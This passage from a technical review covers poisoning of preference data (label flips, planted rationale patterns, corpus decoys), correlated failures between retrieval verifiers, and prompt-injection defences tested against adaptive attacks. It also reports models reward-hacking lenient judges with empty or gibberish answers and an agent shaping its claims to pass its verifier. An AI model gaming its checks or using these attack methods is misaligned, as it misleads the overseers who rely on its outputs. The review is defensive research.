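DPO lowered attack success by 9 points and mathematical accuracy by almost 13. If this test also used 100 questions, the 9-point fall could easily be due to chance. The poor result is unsurprising, because preference pairs about mathematics don't mark an invented chemistry textbook as worse. DPO might still remove a planted habit when the rejected outputs contain it.

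Preference tuning can also plant a pattern in reasoning. Chaudhari and colleagues cite BoT, an earlier attack that used fine-tuning or DPO to make models skip their reasoning when a trigger appears. An attack like Thought-Transfer on a search rationale would keep the useful instruction and add the planted one. For example, "Look for 'shall not exceed', often under 'Commercial Adjustments'" could still lead to the true clause and so be labelled as chosen. METEORA may already allow such additions by accident, as in the governing-law example. But it builds its pairs from the model's own rationales, so the attacker would need a way to insert or influence those rationales.

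### Flipped labels and Trim-K

The most direct attack swaps the chosen and rejected outputs in existing pairs. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analysed such flips for log-linear models, in which every output has a fixed list of features and training adjusts only one weight per feature. Let *v* be the features of the chosen output minus those of the rejected one, and *m* the margin. The pair's contribution to the gradient is

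honest label: −β · (1 − σ(*m*)) · *v*

flipped label: β · σ(*m*) · *v*

Subtracting the first line from the second gives β*v*, so flipping a label shifts the gradient by β*v* at any point in training. At a margin of 0, the multipliers of β*v* are −0.5 and 0.5. At a margin of 2, they are −0.12 and 0.88. The difference is 1 in both cases.

An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every possible flip in advance. They choose the weights they want the model to have, calculate the total gradient of the honest data at those weights, and look for a set of flips that cancels it. Once the total is close to zero, training does little to move the model away from those weights. One of Yang and colleagues' methods selects the flips one at a time, each time taking the pair whose shift aligns best with what remains to be cancelled.

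The same researchers built a defence on this result in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). A flip reverses the direction of *v* but leaves its length unchanged, so a developer can calculate each pair's possible impact, β‖*v*‖, without knowing whether its label was flipped. Their method, Trim-K, deletes the *K* pairs with the highest possible impact and trains on the rest, without trying to identify the flipped labels.

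The guarantee holds if *K* is at least the true number of flips. For *N* pairs, let *S* be the sum of the *K* highest impacts and δ the next highest. The average gradient after trimming then differs from that of the full honest data by at most

(*K*δ + *S*) / *N* + *K*δ / (*N* − *K*)

The first term covers the honest information lost through deletion, and the second covers flips among the remaining pairs. If training also stays within a bounded region around the reference model, this limits how far the final model can drift.

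This limit cannot show that trimming is better than leaving the data alone, because it is never lower than *S*/*N*, the most that *K* flips could shift the average gradient without trimming. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, *K* is 100, and the top 100 pairs each have an impact of 1 while the others each have 0.2. Without trimming, 100 flips could shift the average gradient by at most 0.1. With trimming, the surviving flips could shift it by at most 0.022, but the loss of honest information could add as much as 0.12, which gives a limit of 0.142. A tighter version of the limit uses the actual loss of honest information, which may be much smaller. Yang and colleagues note that their guarantees do not rank one method above another, so the case for Trim-K rests on experiments.

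The test used 160,000 pairs from a public dataset of Reddit preferences, and each attack flipped 30% of the labels. The table shows the KL divergence between each trained model and one trained by DPO on honest data, over sets of 100 candidate answers. Lower is better. The penalty discourages the weights from moving away from the reference model's.

| Attack | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
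|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*K* = 0) | 0 | 0.069 | 0 | 0.069 |
| Random flips | 0.041 | 0.087 | 0.039 | 0.092 |
| Flips of the highest-impact pairs | 0.155 | 0.109 | 0.018 | 0.080 |
| Flips chosen to reach a target | 0.289 | 0.130 | 0.335 | 0.118 |

Trim-K's best result comes from an attack on exactly the pairs it deletes. In the targeted attack, which is a more serious test, only 42% of the flips were among the deleted pairs, and Trim-K alone did worse than no defence. Trim-K with the penalty did much better, but most of that improvement came from the penalty, which has a drawback even when the data are not poisoned. Two older methods, designed to handle changes in the kind of data rather than attacks, scored 0.103 and 0.107 against the targeted flips, slightly better than Trim-K with the penalty.

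Overestimating *K* also introduces error. When the researchers deleted 30% of a completely honest set, the resulting model was 0.018 away from the one trained on all of it. A softer version of Trim-K, which gives high-impact pairs less weight instead of deleting them, reduced this distance to 0.007.

These models were small and used features from a frozen encoder. In a full language model, *v* becomes the difference between the gradients of the two outputs' log-probabilities, which changes during training, so the guarantee no longer applies. A preliminary test with a tiny neural network compared only DPO and versions of Trim-K, each with and without the penalty. Against a targeted attack on 30% of the labels, Trim-K with the penalty did best, and Trim-K alone again did worse than plain DPO. For rationales, the method might also remove the clearest examples, since high-impact pairs are those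 whose two texts differ most in their features. Its guarantee covers only flipped labels, not "Commercial Adjustments" added to a chosen rationale.

### Wrong labels from a poisoned corpus

Automatic labelling gives attackers another route, which doesn't require editing the preference file. METEORA's labels depend on search results, so text planted in the searched documents could change them. None of the experiments above tests this, and what follows is inference.

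Take the ceiling and fees rationales from the earlier example, of which only the ceiling one reads the question correctly. Suppose their similarities to two passages in a training contract are:

| Rationale | True clause | Planted decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Fees | 0.70 | 0.55 |

If the labelling procedure checks only the best match, the ceiling rationale now retrieves the decoy and fails, while the fees rationale still retrieves the true clause. So the decoy makes the procedure mark the worse rationale as chosen without anyone making a judgement, and nothing in the resulting pair shows that the label is wrong. A procedure that accepted several chunks per rationale would be harder to manipulate, because the decoy would have to push the true clause out of the selection.

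Reversing a well-supported habit this way would take many decoys. In the earlier example of 100 contracts, the ceiling rationale was marked better about 72 times and the fees rationale about twice. Suppose a decoy always defeats the ceiling rationale and never affects the fees one. With decoys in 10 of the contracts, the expected counts are still about 65 and 4. The attacker would need decoys in about 78 contracts to make the counts equal. A type of question with only a handful of contracts in the training set would be much easier to corrupt.

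METEORA's expert annotations limit the damage, because a rationale that finds only the decoy still counts as a failure. A cheaper system might let a language model decide which passage is the correct evidence. If that model accepted decoys, rationales that lead to planted text would become the chosen ones, and each would train the generator to produce more like them. METEORA's training pairs come from existing datasets, so a contract poisoned today cannot change them. The risk is greater for a system that regularly rebuilds its pairs from a live collection, because the same planted document could corrupt both the next round of training and the searches that follow.

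## Whether preference-tuned components fail together

A planted clause has to get past METEORA's selector and verifier before it can mislead the answering model. The verifier helps only if it catches clauses the selector missed. If their failures are correlated, meaning that they err on the same inputs more often than independent components would, the verifier protects less than its error rate suggests.

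### What correlation costs

Suppose that two checks each miss 30% of bad items. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. For the general case, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity:

joint misses = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors. With both rates at 0.3, the square-root term is 0.21. A correlation of 0.5 therefore adds 0.105 to the 0.09 expected from independent errors, so 19.5% of bad items get past both checks.

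| Correlation | Missed by both, % | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 70.0 |
| 0.25 | 14.3 | 52.5 |
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 35.0 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 0 |

The joint miss rate cannot exceed the miss rate of the better check, however strong the correlation, so accuracy can matter more than independence. If the correlation is 0.5 and the joint miss rate is 19.5%, halving the correlation lowers the joint rate to 14.3%, while halving the second check's miss rate instead lowers it to 12.7%.

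Two unrelated checks will both tend to miss passages that are harder to judge, so a correlation between their failures is not enough to show that the checks are related.

### Four things components can share

Two components may share starting weights, preference data or a training objective, or one may pass text to the other. Each of these links should produce a different kind of correlated failure.

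| Shared factor | Predicted failure | What should weaken the link |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Both lack the same knowledge and misread the same clauses, on any subject | Building one component from an unrelated model |
| Preference data | Both favour the same accidental or planted patterns, on inputs that contain them | Training one component on different pairs |
| Training objective | Both have the same kind of weakness, but not necessarily on the same inputs | Training one component with a different loss |
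| Text passed between them | A mistake in the first component's text misleads the second, however different the models | Withholding the text |

If the generator and verifier start from a model that confuses an indemnity with a limit on liability, the generator may search for indemnities when it needs a limit on liability, and the verifier may accept the results. If poisoned pairs favour the heading "Commercial Adjustments", every component trained on them may learn to rely on it. A shared training objective is the weakest reason to expect components to fail together. DPO may leave two models dependent on particular words, but if they learned from different pairs they will depend on different words, and one could catch what the other missed.

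METEORA's components could fail together because one Llama model serves as generator, verifier and answering model, and because the verifier reads the generator's rationales. Shared training on rationale pairs cannot be a cause, since only the generator was trained on them.

### One set of rationales, used twice

METEORA's selector and verifier both rely on the generator's rationales. Saxena and colleagues report that 87% of the poisoned text the verifier detected was flagged as an instruction violation, meaning that the chunk did not fit the rationales. In their figures for separate datasets, the share ranges from about 77% for research papers to 100% for merger agreements, but the average is nearer 92%.

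A planted passage that fits the rationales lacks this main signal. The verifier flagged 41% of poisoned chunks on average, but only about 3% for factual errors or contradictions. If those two kinds of flag stayed as rare, a passage that fit the rationales would have about a 97% chance of getting past the verifier, up from 59%. This is a rough estimate, because the verifier might flag a false statement once it had no easier reason to reject the chunk. The same wording would also help the passage past the selector, so an attacker who guessed the rationales would weaken both checks with one passage.

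The two checks work differently, however. The selector compares embeddings, while the verifier reads the text. In a timing test, adding the verifier reduced the system's input from about 18,700 tokens to 12,200, so it seems to have discarded roughly a third of what the selector chose. Saxena and colleagues do not report how often the selector picked poisoned chunks, so the correlation between the two checks' failures cannot be calculated from their results.

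Their human evaluation suggests that detection depends on who or what applies the rationales, as well as on the rationales themselves. Four annotators looked at 100 examples, each with a chunk, the flagging instructions and the verifier's flags, and judged whether the instructions would identify the chunk as poisoned. They were right 86% of the time. If the rationales caused the poison to be missed, people using them would presumably have done worse. But the annotators had the verifier's flags to help them, and the 86% is overall accuracy, not the share of poisoned chunks detected.

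The poisoning test also incidentally checks whether shared weights make a verifier lenient, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both wrote and verified the false passages for the research papers. If it were lenient towards its own writing, it should have flagged the fewest chunks there. It flagged 42%, close to the average, and it flagged more of them as factual errors (9.6%) than on any other dataset. These results show no sign of leniency, but the evidence is weak because the datasets differ in many other ways.

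Saxena and colleagues take the 87% as a sign that attackers target the system's procedure. But their test planted only false facts, so the mix of flags shows how the verifier labels false facts, not what attackers target. To learn whether the verifier can tell false facts from attempts to change the procedure, they would have to give it both and compare the flags.

### How often language models share mistakes

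No study has measured correlated failure between a tuned rationale generator and its verifier. The evidence on general language models is much better, and it suggests that even unrelated models make many of the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 71 models on another, it was 60%, compared with 33%. Comparing with random choice probably overstates the excess agreement, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others.

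Sharing a base architecture raised agreement on the first leaderboard by 7.6 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6. Both increases are modest compared with the level of about 40%, so most of the agreement does not depend on a declared relationship. More accurate models also agreed more, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a measure of overlapping mistakes that corrects for chance agreement. Relationships can also be undisclosed. On the second leaderboard, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

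These percentages cannot go into the formula for joint misses, because they start from questions that both models had already missed. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation itself. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority view counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

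effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) · average ρ]

The nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

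Hard items explain some of this. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the people disagreed and found that it accounted for only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer scale. But a third of the items came from the group on which people disagreed most, and some of the shared "errors" there may be reasonable readings that lost a close vote.

In *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested judges that checked product labels for online shops, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between those from different families. The 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 independent votes. If two checks each missed 30% of bad items and their errors were correlated to the same degree, both would miss about 20% of bad items within a family and 16% across families.

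Gorbett and colleagues found an even smaller benefit from mixing families. They tested 15 open models, from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on sets of true and false statements. For this comparison, a linear probe on each model's internal activations classified the statements as true or false. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements classified as true for both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

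They also propose a way to find shared errors without knowing the right answers. They pair each statement with its complement, so exactly one of the two is true, and any model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they both accept the true one as well. The contradictions prove that the models share errors on at least 6% of pairs. The other 4% go undetected, because accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one looks the same as a confident correct answer. A good planted clause would probably cause errors of this second kind. If it led both a verifier and an answering model to accept that liability was unlimited, both would also consistently reject the statement that it was capped.

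Correlated readers can still be worth having. *ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026) describes a system that identifies attack techniques in reports on computer intrusions. Several models with specialised roles propose techniques, then debate the ones that only some of them proposed. Replacing the debate with a single call to a verifier lowered the F1 score by up to 15 points. But the system accepts unanimous proposals without debate, so a mistake that all the models make goes unchecked. Kohli's nine judges were wrong 9% of the time even when they were unanimous.

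### When a judge taught the model it judges

Training data can link two models even if they have different starting weights. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train a separate copy of a smaller model on each teacher's answers. The three teachers then judged the students by comparing their answers to new questions.

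The leakage score measures how much each judge favours its own student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the mean of this relative difference across both students in a pair. Both judges read the same answers, so a positive score reflects a difference between the judges.

| Teachers and judges | Students based on Mistral-7B, % | Students based on Qwen-2.5-14B, % |
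|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1 | 1.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large leakage score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, so each rates the other's student as highly as its own, or Gemini's style may be unusually distinctive. The scores rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, which supports the idea that the preference is passed on through the data. The main experiment has no human ratings, so it cannot show which judge was right.

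METEORA's labels come from search results rather than a judge, so this kind of leakage should not arise there. It could arise if the verifier's own model labelled the rationales instead. The generator would then learn to write what the verifier already approves of, and the verifier's approval would be weak evidence that a rationale was sound.

### Answers with no content

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a striking example of a weakness that many judges share. They noticed it when a reinforcement learning run collapsed. The model in training had begun to produce short, generic openings with no solution after them, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them.

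Each judge had the easy task of deciding whether a response reached the correct answer, which it was given along with the question. Zhao and colleagues submitted ten responses with no content on five sets of questions. Some responses were only punctuation or a blank space, and others were stock phrases that announce a solution. Three of the sets were in mathematics, one required general reasoning and one covered many subjects. The table shows how often each judge accepted these responses. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one set.

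| Judge | Many subjects, average % | All five sets, average % | Worst case, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| Omni-Judge, fine-tuned | 19.6 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| General-Verifier, fine-tuned | 4.6 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
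| Multi-sub RM, fine-tuned | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM-32B, repaired | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| Master-RM-7B, repaired | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Every unrepaired judge accepted some of these responses, so the weakness crosses model families, but its severity varies widely. On the multi-subject questions, the general-purpose judges' average error rates ranged from 0.7% to 66.2%. The same judge could also do well on one question set and poorly on another. Claude accepted under 1% of the empty responses on the multi-subject questions but about 26 to 28% on the two harder mathematics sets.

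The study does not report whether the judges failed on the same questions. On the first set, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B could both have erred on anywhere from 18% to 51% of questions, while Llama-3-70B and Claude could both have erred on at most 0.7%. A developer choosing a second judge for that set could therefore have picked Claude for its low error rate alone, without knowing how the judges' errors were correlated.

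Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses about five times as often as Qwen2.5-7B, even though the two models come from the same family. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the overall rate for the larger model from 67% to 51% but raised it for the smaller one from 13% to 40%. The same weights produce all five votes, so there is no strong reason to expect voting to cancel a model's systematic errors.

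The judge's input can matter more than its weights. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B's error rate on school mathematics fell from 88% to zero, although its weights were unchanged. On the general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62% to 50%. When the question was included, the judge may have been solving it and checking the correct answer against its own solution, while making little use of the response. METEORA's verifier receives both the question and the rationales, and nobody has tried removing either.

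To repair the weakness, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 responses from GPT-4o-mini, cut each to its first sentence, labelled it as wrong, and added it to an existing set of 160,000 responses with verdicts. Supervised fine-tuning on the combined set produced the two Master-RM models. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data.

Multi-sub RM starts from the same model as Master-RM-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, but was trained on the original 160,000 examples alone. That training lowered the average error rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the additions to Master-RM-7B's training data lowered it to 0.1%. On normal answers, the two models agreed with human judges almost equally, scoring 0.90 for Master-RM-7B and 0.91 for Multi-sub RM on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The test does not cover an attacker who knows about the additions, and Zhao and colleagues leave misleading phrases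 at the end of a response to future work.

The original 160,000 verdicts came from Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that had rewarded empty answers in the collapsed run. Multi-sub RM learned from those verdicts but still rejected nearly all the empty responses. Most of the training responses were presumably real attempts, which Qwen2.5-72B could judge well. A source of labels therefore passes on only the weaknesses that affect the labels in the training set.

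### Verifiers under pressure

A verifier that does well on ordinary answers can still fail once another model starts to exploit it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied this in mathematics. Checkers that follow handwritten rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of correct ones on average, often because the format was unfamiliar. The researchers therefore had a language model recheck every answer the rules rejected. When a small untuned model did the rechecking, reinforcement learning raised average test accuracy to 57.3%, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone.

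The small model was then fine-tuned on examples of verification, without DPO. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%. But after about 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the model being trained began earning rewards by producing single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. The rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell, and the best accuracy reached was 55.6%.

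This system passes an answer if either check accepts it, so one verifier that wrongly accepts a bad answer is enough to let it through. METEORA is safer in this respect because a planted chunk must get past both the selector and the verifier.

Huang and colleagues next tested a range of verifiers with deliberate attacks. Fine-tuning had made their own verifier easier to fool with misleading opening phrases (35% of attempts succeeded, up from 22%) and injected instructions (16%, up from 5%), but harder to fool with gibberish (11%, down from 21%). Two xVerify models, which give a verdict without first writing any reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of attacks of the main types. One of them also remained robust in reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this partly to the lack of intermediate text that an attacker could steer. But the xVerify models were also trained differently, so the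 comparison does not isolate that cause.

The two studies' results for Qwen2.5-72B seem to conflict. The model accepted most of Zhao and colleagues' empty responses, but only 0.4% of the empty symbols in Huang and colleagues' test. The questions and prompts differed, and the effect of removing the question suggests that the prompt could account for much of the gap. A judge's error rate therefore depends on both the model and its prompt, so developers cannot assume that it will carry over to a new system.

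In *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) examined a verifier that checks rationales directly. Their agent, a language model, designs small machine-learning systems and explains its choices, for example by claiming that a certain input feature is important. The verifier removes that feature, retrains the system and measures how far accuracy falls. An explanation's score is based on the average fall across its claims, so the agent could raise the score by leaving out weak claims.

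The agent did not discover the trick of making fewer claims, even when the verifier's influence on the search was more than a hundred times its original level. It was capable of this, since it made 18 to 35% fewer claims on four of the six tasks when told to make fewer. The failure to find gaming is weak evidence of robustness. With 15 runs per task, the study could detect only strong trends. The agent also had at most 38 attempts in a run, and its feedback never mentioned the number of claims. Lee and colleagues call the result largely structural.

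In another test, the agent could consult the verifier before submitting its explanation. On four of the six tasks, it then made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed, although most of these changes were within the normal variation between runs. On three tasks, the explanations scored at least 50% lower in a separate check on new data, with the score for credit applications falling from 0.034 to 0.016. The scoring method treats small systems differently, which may explain part of the decline.

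This verifier was a retraining procedure, not a language model, so it shared no weights or preference data with the agent. The agent could still select claims that would pass. METEORA's generator has no such opportunity, because its training labels come from the search and it is not given the verifier's decisions. Developers would create that opportunity if they rewarded rationales for passing the verifier.

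### Is preference tuning the cause?

The evidence so far does not show that preference tuning in particular causes these failures. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier failed without DPO. Multi-sub RM also did, though to a lesser extent, accepting one empty response 11.5% of the time on one set of questions. Preference leakage appeared after supervised fine-tuning. The general-purpose judges in Zhao and colleagues' test were all chat models, which developers normally tune on preferences, yet on the same questions some were almost immune and others failed most of the time, a range that preference tuning alone cannot explain.

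Some evidence suggests that preference data can cause the same failure in different models. In the DPOison-VL experiments, the same poisoned pairs produced the same errors in models with different starting weights, though less reliably than in the model the attacker had prepared them for. This supports the prediction for shared data when the data is deliberately corrupted, but it does not show that uncorrupted preference pairs make components fail together.

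A controlled comparison would change one shared factor at a time. Researchers could start with a generator and a verifier built from the same model. They would train the generator with DPO on pairs of rationales, and the verifier with DPO on pairs of verdicts about the chunks those rationales found, so that both learned from the same searches. The verifier would also read the rationales. Four variations would each alter one thing:

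- Starting weights: build the verifier from an unrelated model.
- Preference data: take the verifier's pairs from searches of other contracts.
- Training objective: train the verifier by supervised fine-tuning on the chosen verdicts.
- Shared text: give the verifier the question but not the rationales.

The generator does not judge chunks, so it would have to be counted as failing when its rationales led the selector to a planted chunk. The verifier would need to judge every planted chunk, including those the selector did not choose. If it judged only the selected ones, as it does in METEORA, the researchers would know its errors only where the generator had already failed, and they could not calculate a correlation.

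They would also have to report each component's error rate as well as the correlation, because a more accurate verifier lowers joint misses even if its errors are just as correlated with the generator's. With both miss rates at 30%, about 170 planted chunks per variation would give an 80% chance of distinguishing joint misses of 9% from 19.5%. Gorbett and colleagues saw the correlation differ between model families, from 0.36 to 0.26. A change of that size would move joint misses by only about two points, and detecting it would take roughly 4,700 chunks per variation. A small experiment could therefore reveal a strong dependence on the shared rationales but probably wouldn't detect a modest effect of DPO.

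## Defences and how well they hold

Developers can try to stop a planted clause by training the models differently, changing how they select or check chunks, or making the rationales harder to guess. The tests below used chat models, agents and ordinary RAG systems, not DPO-tuned rationale generators. Attackers who adapt to a defence have repeatedly broken defences that had stopped nearly every fixed attack.

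### Preference pairs that contain an attack

One defence is to include attacks in the preference pairs. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) does this for embedded instructions. It takes tasks from a public dataset and adds an unrelated instruction to the data that comes with each task. In one example, the model has to write a Python function, and the data reads "Determine whether a number is prime. Do dinosaurs exist?" The chosen output is the function, and the rejected output answers the question about dinosaurs. The pairs need no human labelling, because both outputs come from the original dataset.

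An earlier defence, StruQ, trained models only to produce the right output. The strongest attacks succeeded 27% of the time against StruQ-trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and 45% against StruQ-trained Llama3-8B-Instruct. SecAlign lowered these figures to 1% and 8% with no loss on a test of general helpfulness. Some of the attacks were adapted to the defended model, using its gradients to search for effective strings. But the test was narrow, with 208 inputs and an injection that only asked the model to print "Hacked!".

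In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) later found a serious problem with SecAlign. It had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In agent tasks, the last instruction is often the user's own request, so a defended model could give no response. They therefore moved about half the injections to the beginning. They also replaced the dataset's answers with answers the model itself had written before training. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools.

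| Position of injections | Source of training answers | Tasks completed without an attack, % | Attacks that succeeded, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | 59.8 | 14.7 |
| Always at the end | The model itself | 15.5 | 0.0 |
| Varied | The model itself | 84.5 | 1.9 |
| Varied | An older model | 15.5 | 0.0 |
| Varied | GPT-5 | 57.7 | 7.7 |

The two models with perfect security scores completed few tasks of any kind, so their scores are weak evidence of resistance. Varying the position helped only when the training answers were also suitable. Training on GPT-5's answers gave worse results than training on the model's own, which fits Lai and colleagues' finding that a model learns less from text it would be unlikely to write. The best version completed more tasks than the undefended model, so removing a shortcut cannot be the whole explanation. That version's largest loss across eight benchmarks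 was 2.7 points.

### When the attacker keeps trying

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the Meta-SecAlign recipe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model METEORA uses. Fixed injections succeeded 1.8% of the time. Attackers who could revise their text after seeing the model's responses succeeded on 85 to 95% of inputs, not far below the 99 to 100% with no defence.

Two of the three attackers had 800 attempts at each input and needed only one success. If the attempts were independent, a chance of just under 0.3% per attempt would be enough to succeed on 89% of inputs. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the system can make that many attempts, but one who submits a single contract cannot. The third attacker, a language model trained in advance against the defended model, succeeded on 95% of inputs within ten attempts.

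Chen, Peng and colleagues blame the weak attacks in the training data and the DPO loss itself. DPO measures change from a reference model that is easy to attack, so a pair can look well learned when the model has merely become less gullible than it was. Their loss, SecPO, compares the model's behaviour on the attacked input *x*′ with the reference model's behaviour on the clean input *x*:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(*y*⁺ | *x*′) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log[π(*y*⁻ | *x*′) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)])

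For any one pair, SecPO's update points in the same direction as DPO's but has a different weight. If the injection shifts the reference model's log-odds towards the rejected output by Δ, SecPO's margin is βΔ lower than DPO's. With β = 0.1 and Δ = 30, a pair whose DPO margin has reached 3 has a weight of only 0.05 under DPO, but its SecPO margin is 0 and its weight is still 0.5. SecPO therefore keeps training the model on the pairs where the injection influenced the reference model most.

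The researchers also strengthened the training attacks. For each example, a second model proposed eight injections and a judge scored the responses they produced. This process ran 30 times, and training used the best of the 240 attempts. The search approximates the inner maximum that the DPO loss lacks. The researchers reused the injections found for Llama to train the Qwen model. The table shows the percentage of inputs on which each adaptive attacker succeeded.

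| Model | Attacker | Meta-SecAlign | Stronger attacks, DPO loss | Stronger attacks, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genetic search | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tree search | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained attacker | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Genetic search | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Tree search | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Trained attacker | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

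None of these attackers used the search method from training, so the improvement extends beyond the attack used in training. Better training data accounted for most of Llama's improvement, while the new loss contributed more to Qwen's improvement against the two search attacks. Average scores on six ordinary benchmarks stayed within a point of the undefended models' scores. With the DPO loss, however, the stronger attacks lowered Llama's score on one chat benchmark from 24.0% to 19.4%.

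Many of the successful attacks that Chen, Peng and colleagues examined presented the unwanted action as a necessary step in the user's task. Attacks can also defeat this kind of training by delaying the unwanted action. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), Meta-SecAlign-70B blocked every injection meant to act at once, but 11.8% of those designed to wait succeeded at a later turn. By then the instruction was in the conversation history, outside the part of the input where the model had learned to ignore instructions.

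METEORA's verifier and answering model read documents, so this training could be applied to them too. It would help them resist an instruction to ignore the other clauses. It would do little against a clause stating that liability is unlimited, because that clause contains no command, and a model that treats documents as data is supposed to use it.

### Pairs for a search generator

The equivalent for search rationales would be to plant false clauses in the training contracts and mark any rationale that leads to one as rejected. Nobody seems to have tried this. A simple version could backfire because a decoy can make a sound rationale fail while a mistaken one succeeds, as in the earlier example.

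Developers could make the procedure safer by first keeping only the kinds of rationale that find the true clause in most unaltered contracts, then preferring those that still rank that clause above the decoy. They would need to write new decoys as the generator changed, or the generator would learn to avoid only the old ones. This defence fails if an attacker can imitate every useful description of a liability cap, because no choice of wording will then separate the true clause from the decoy.

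Counterfactual pairs address accidental or planted habits. Each pair contains two versions of a text that differ in one feature, so the label can depend only on that feature. Suppose a rationale recommends looking for "shall not exceed" under "Commercial Adjustments". Developers could delete the heading from the rationale and run the search again. If the search still finds the correct clause, the heading was unnecessary and the shorter rationale can be the chosen one. METEORA's automatic labelling would make these pairs easy to produce, and it would cover altered rationales, which Trim-K does not.

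The closest evidence comes from other tasks. Varying the position of injections removed a surface cue in Meta-SecAlign, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' extra pairs reduced some style biases in reward models but overcorrected others. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links shortcuts learned in defensive training to refusals of harmless requests and poorer results on ordinary inputs, so developers would need to check clean searches after each correction. They also have to suspect a cue before they can build pairs around it. The method would rightly keep "shall not exceed" as a cue because it helps the search, so an attacker could still use that phrase.

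### Keeping passages that agree

At the selection stage, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use agreement between passages to remove planted ones:

1. The answering model answers the question from each passage separately. The system drops passages from which it can get no answer.
2. A small model trained to recognise contradictions compares every pair of answers.
3. The system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers do not contradict one another. If two sets are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
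4. The answering model reads that set and writes the final answer.

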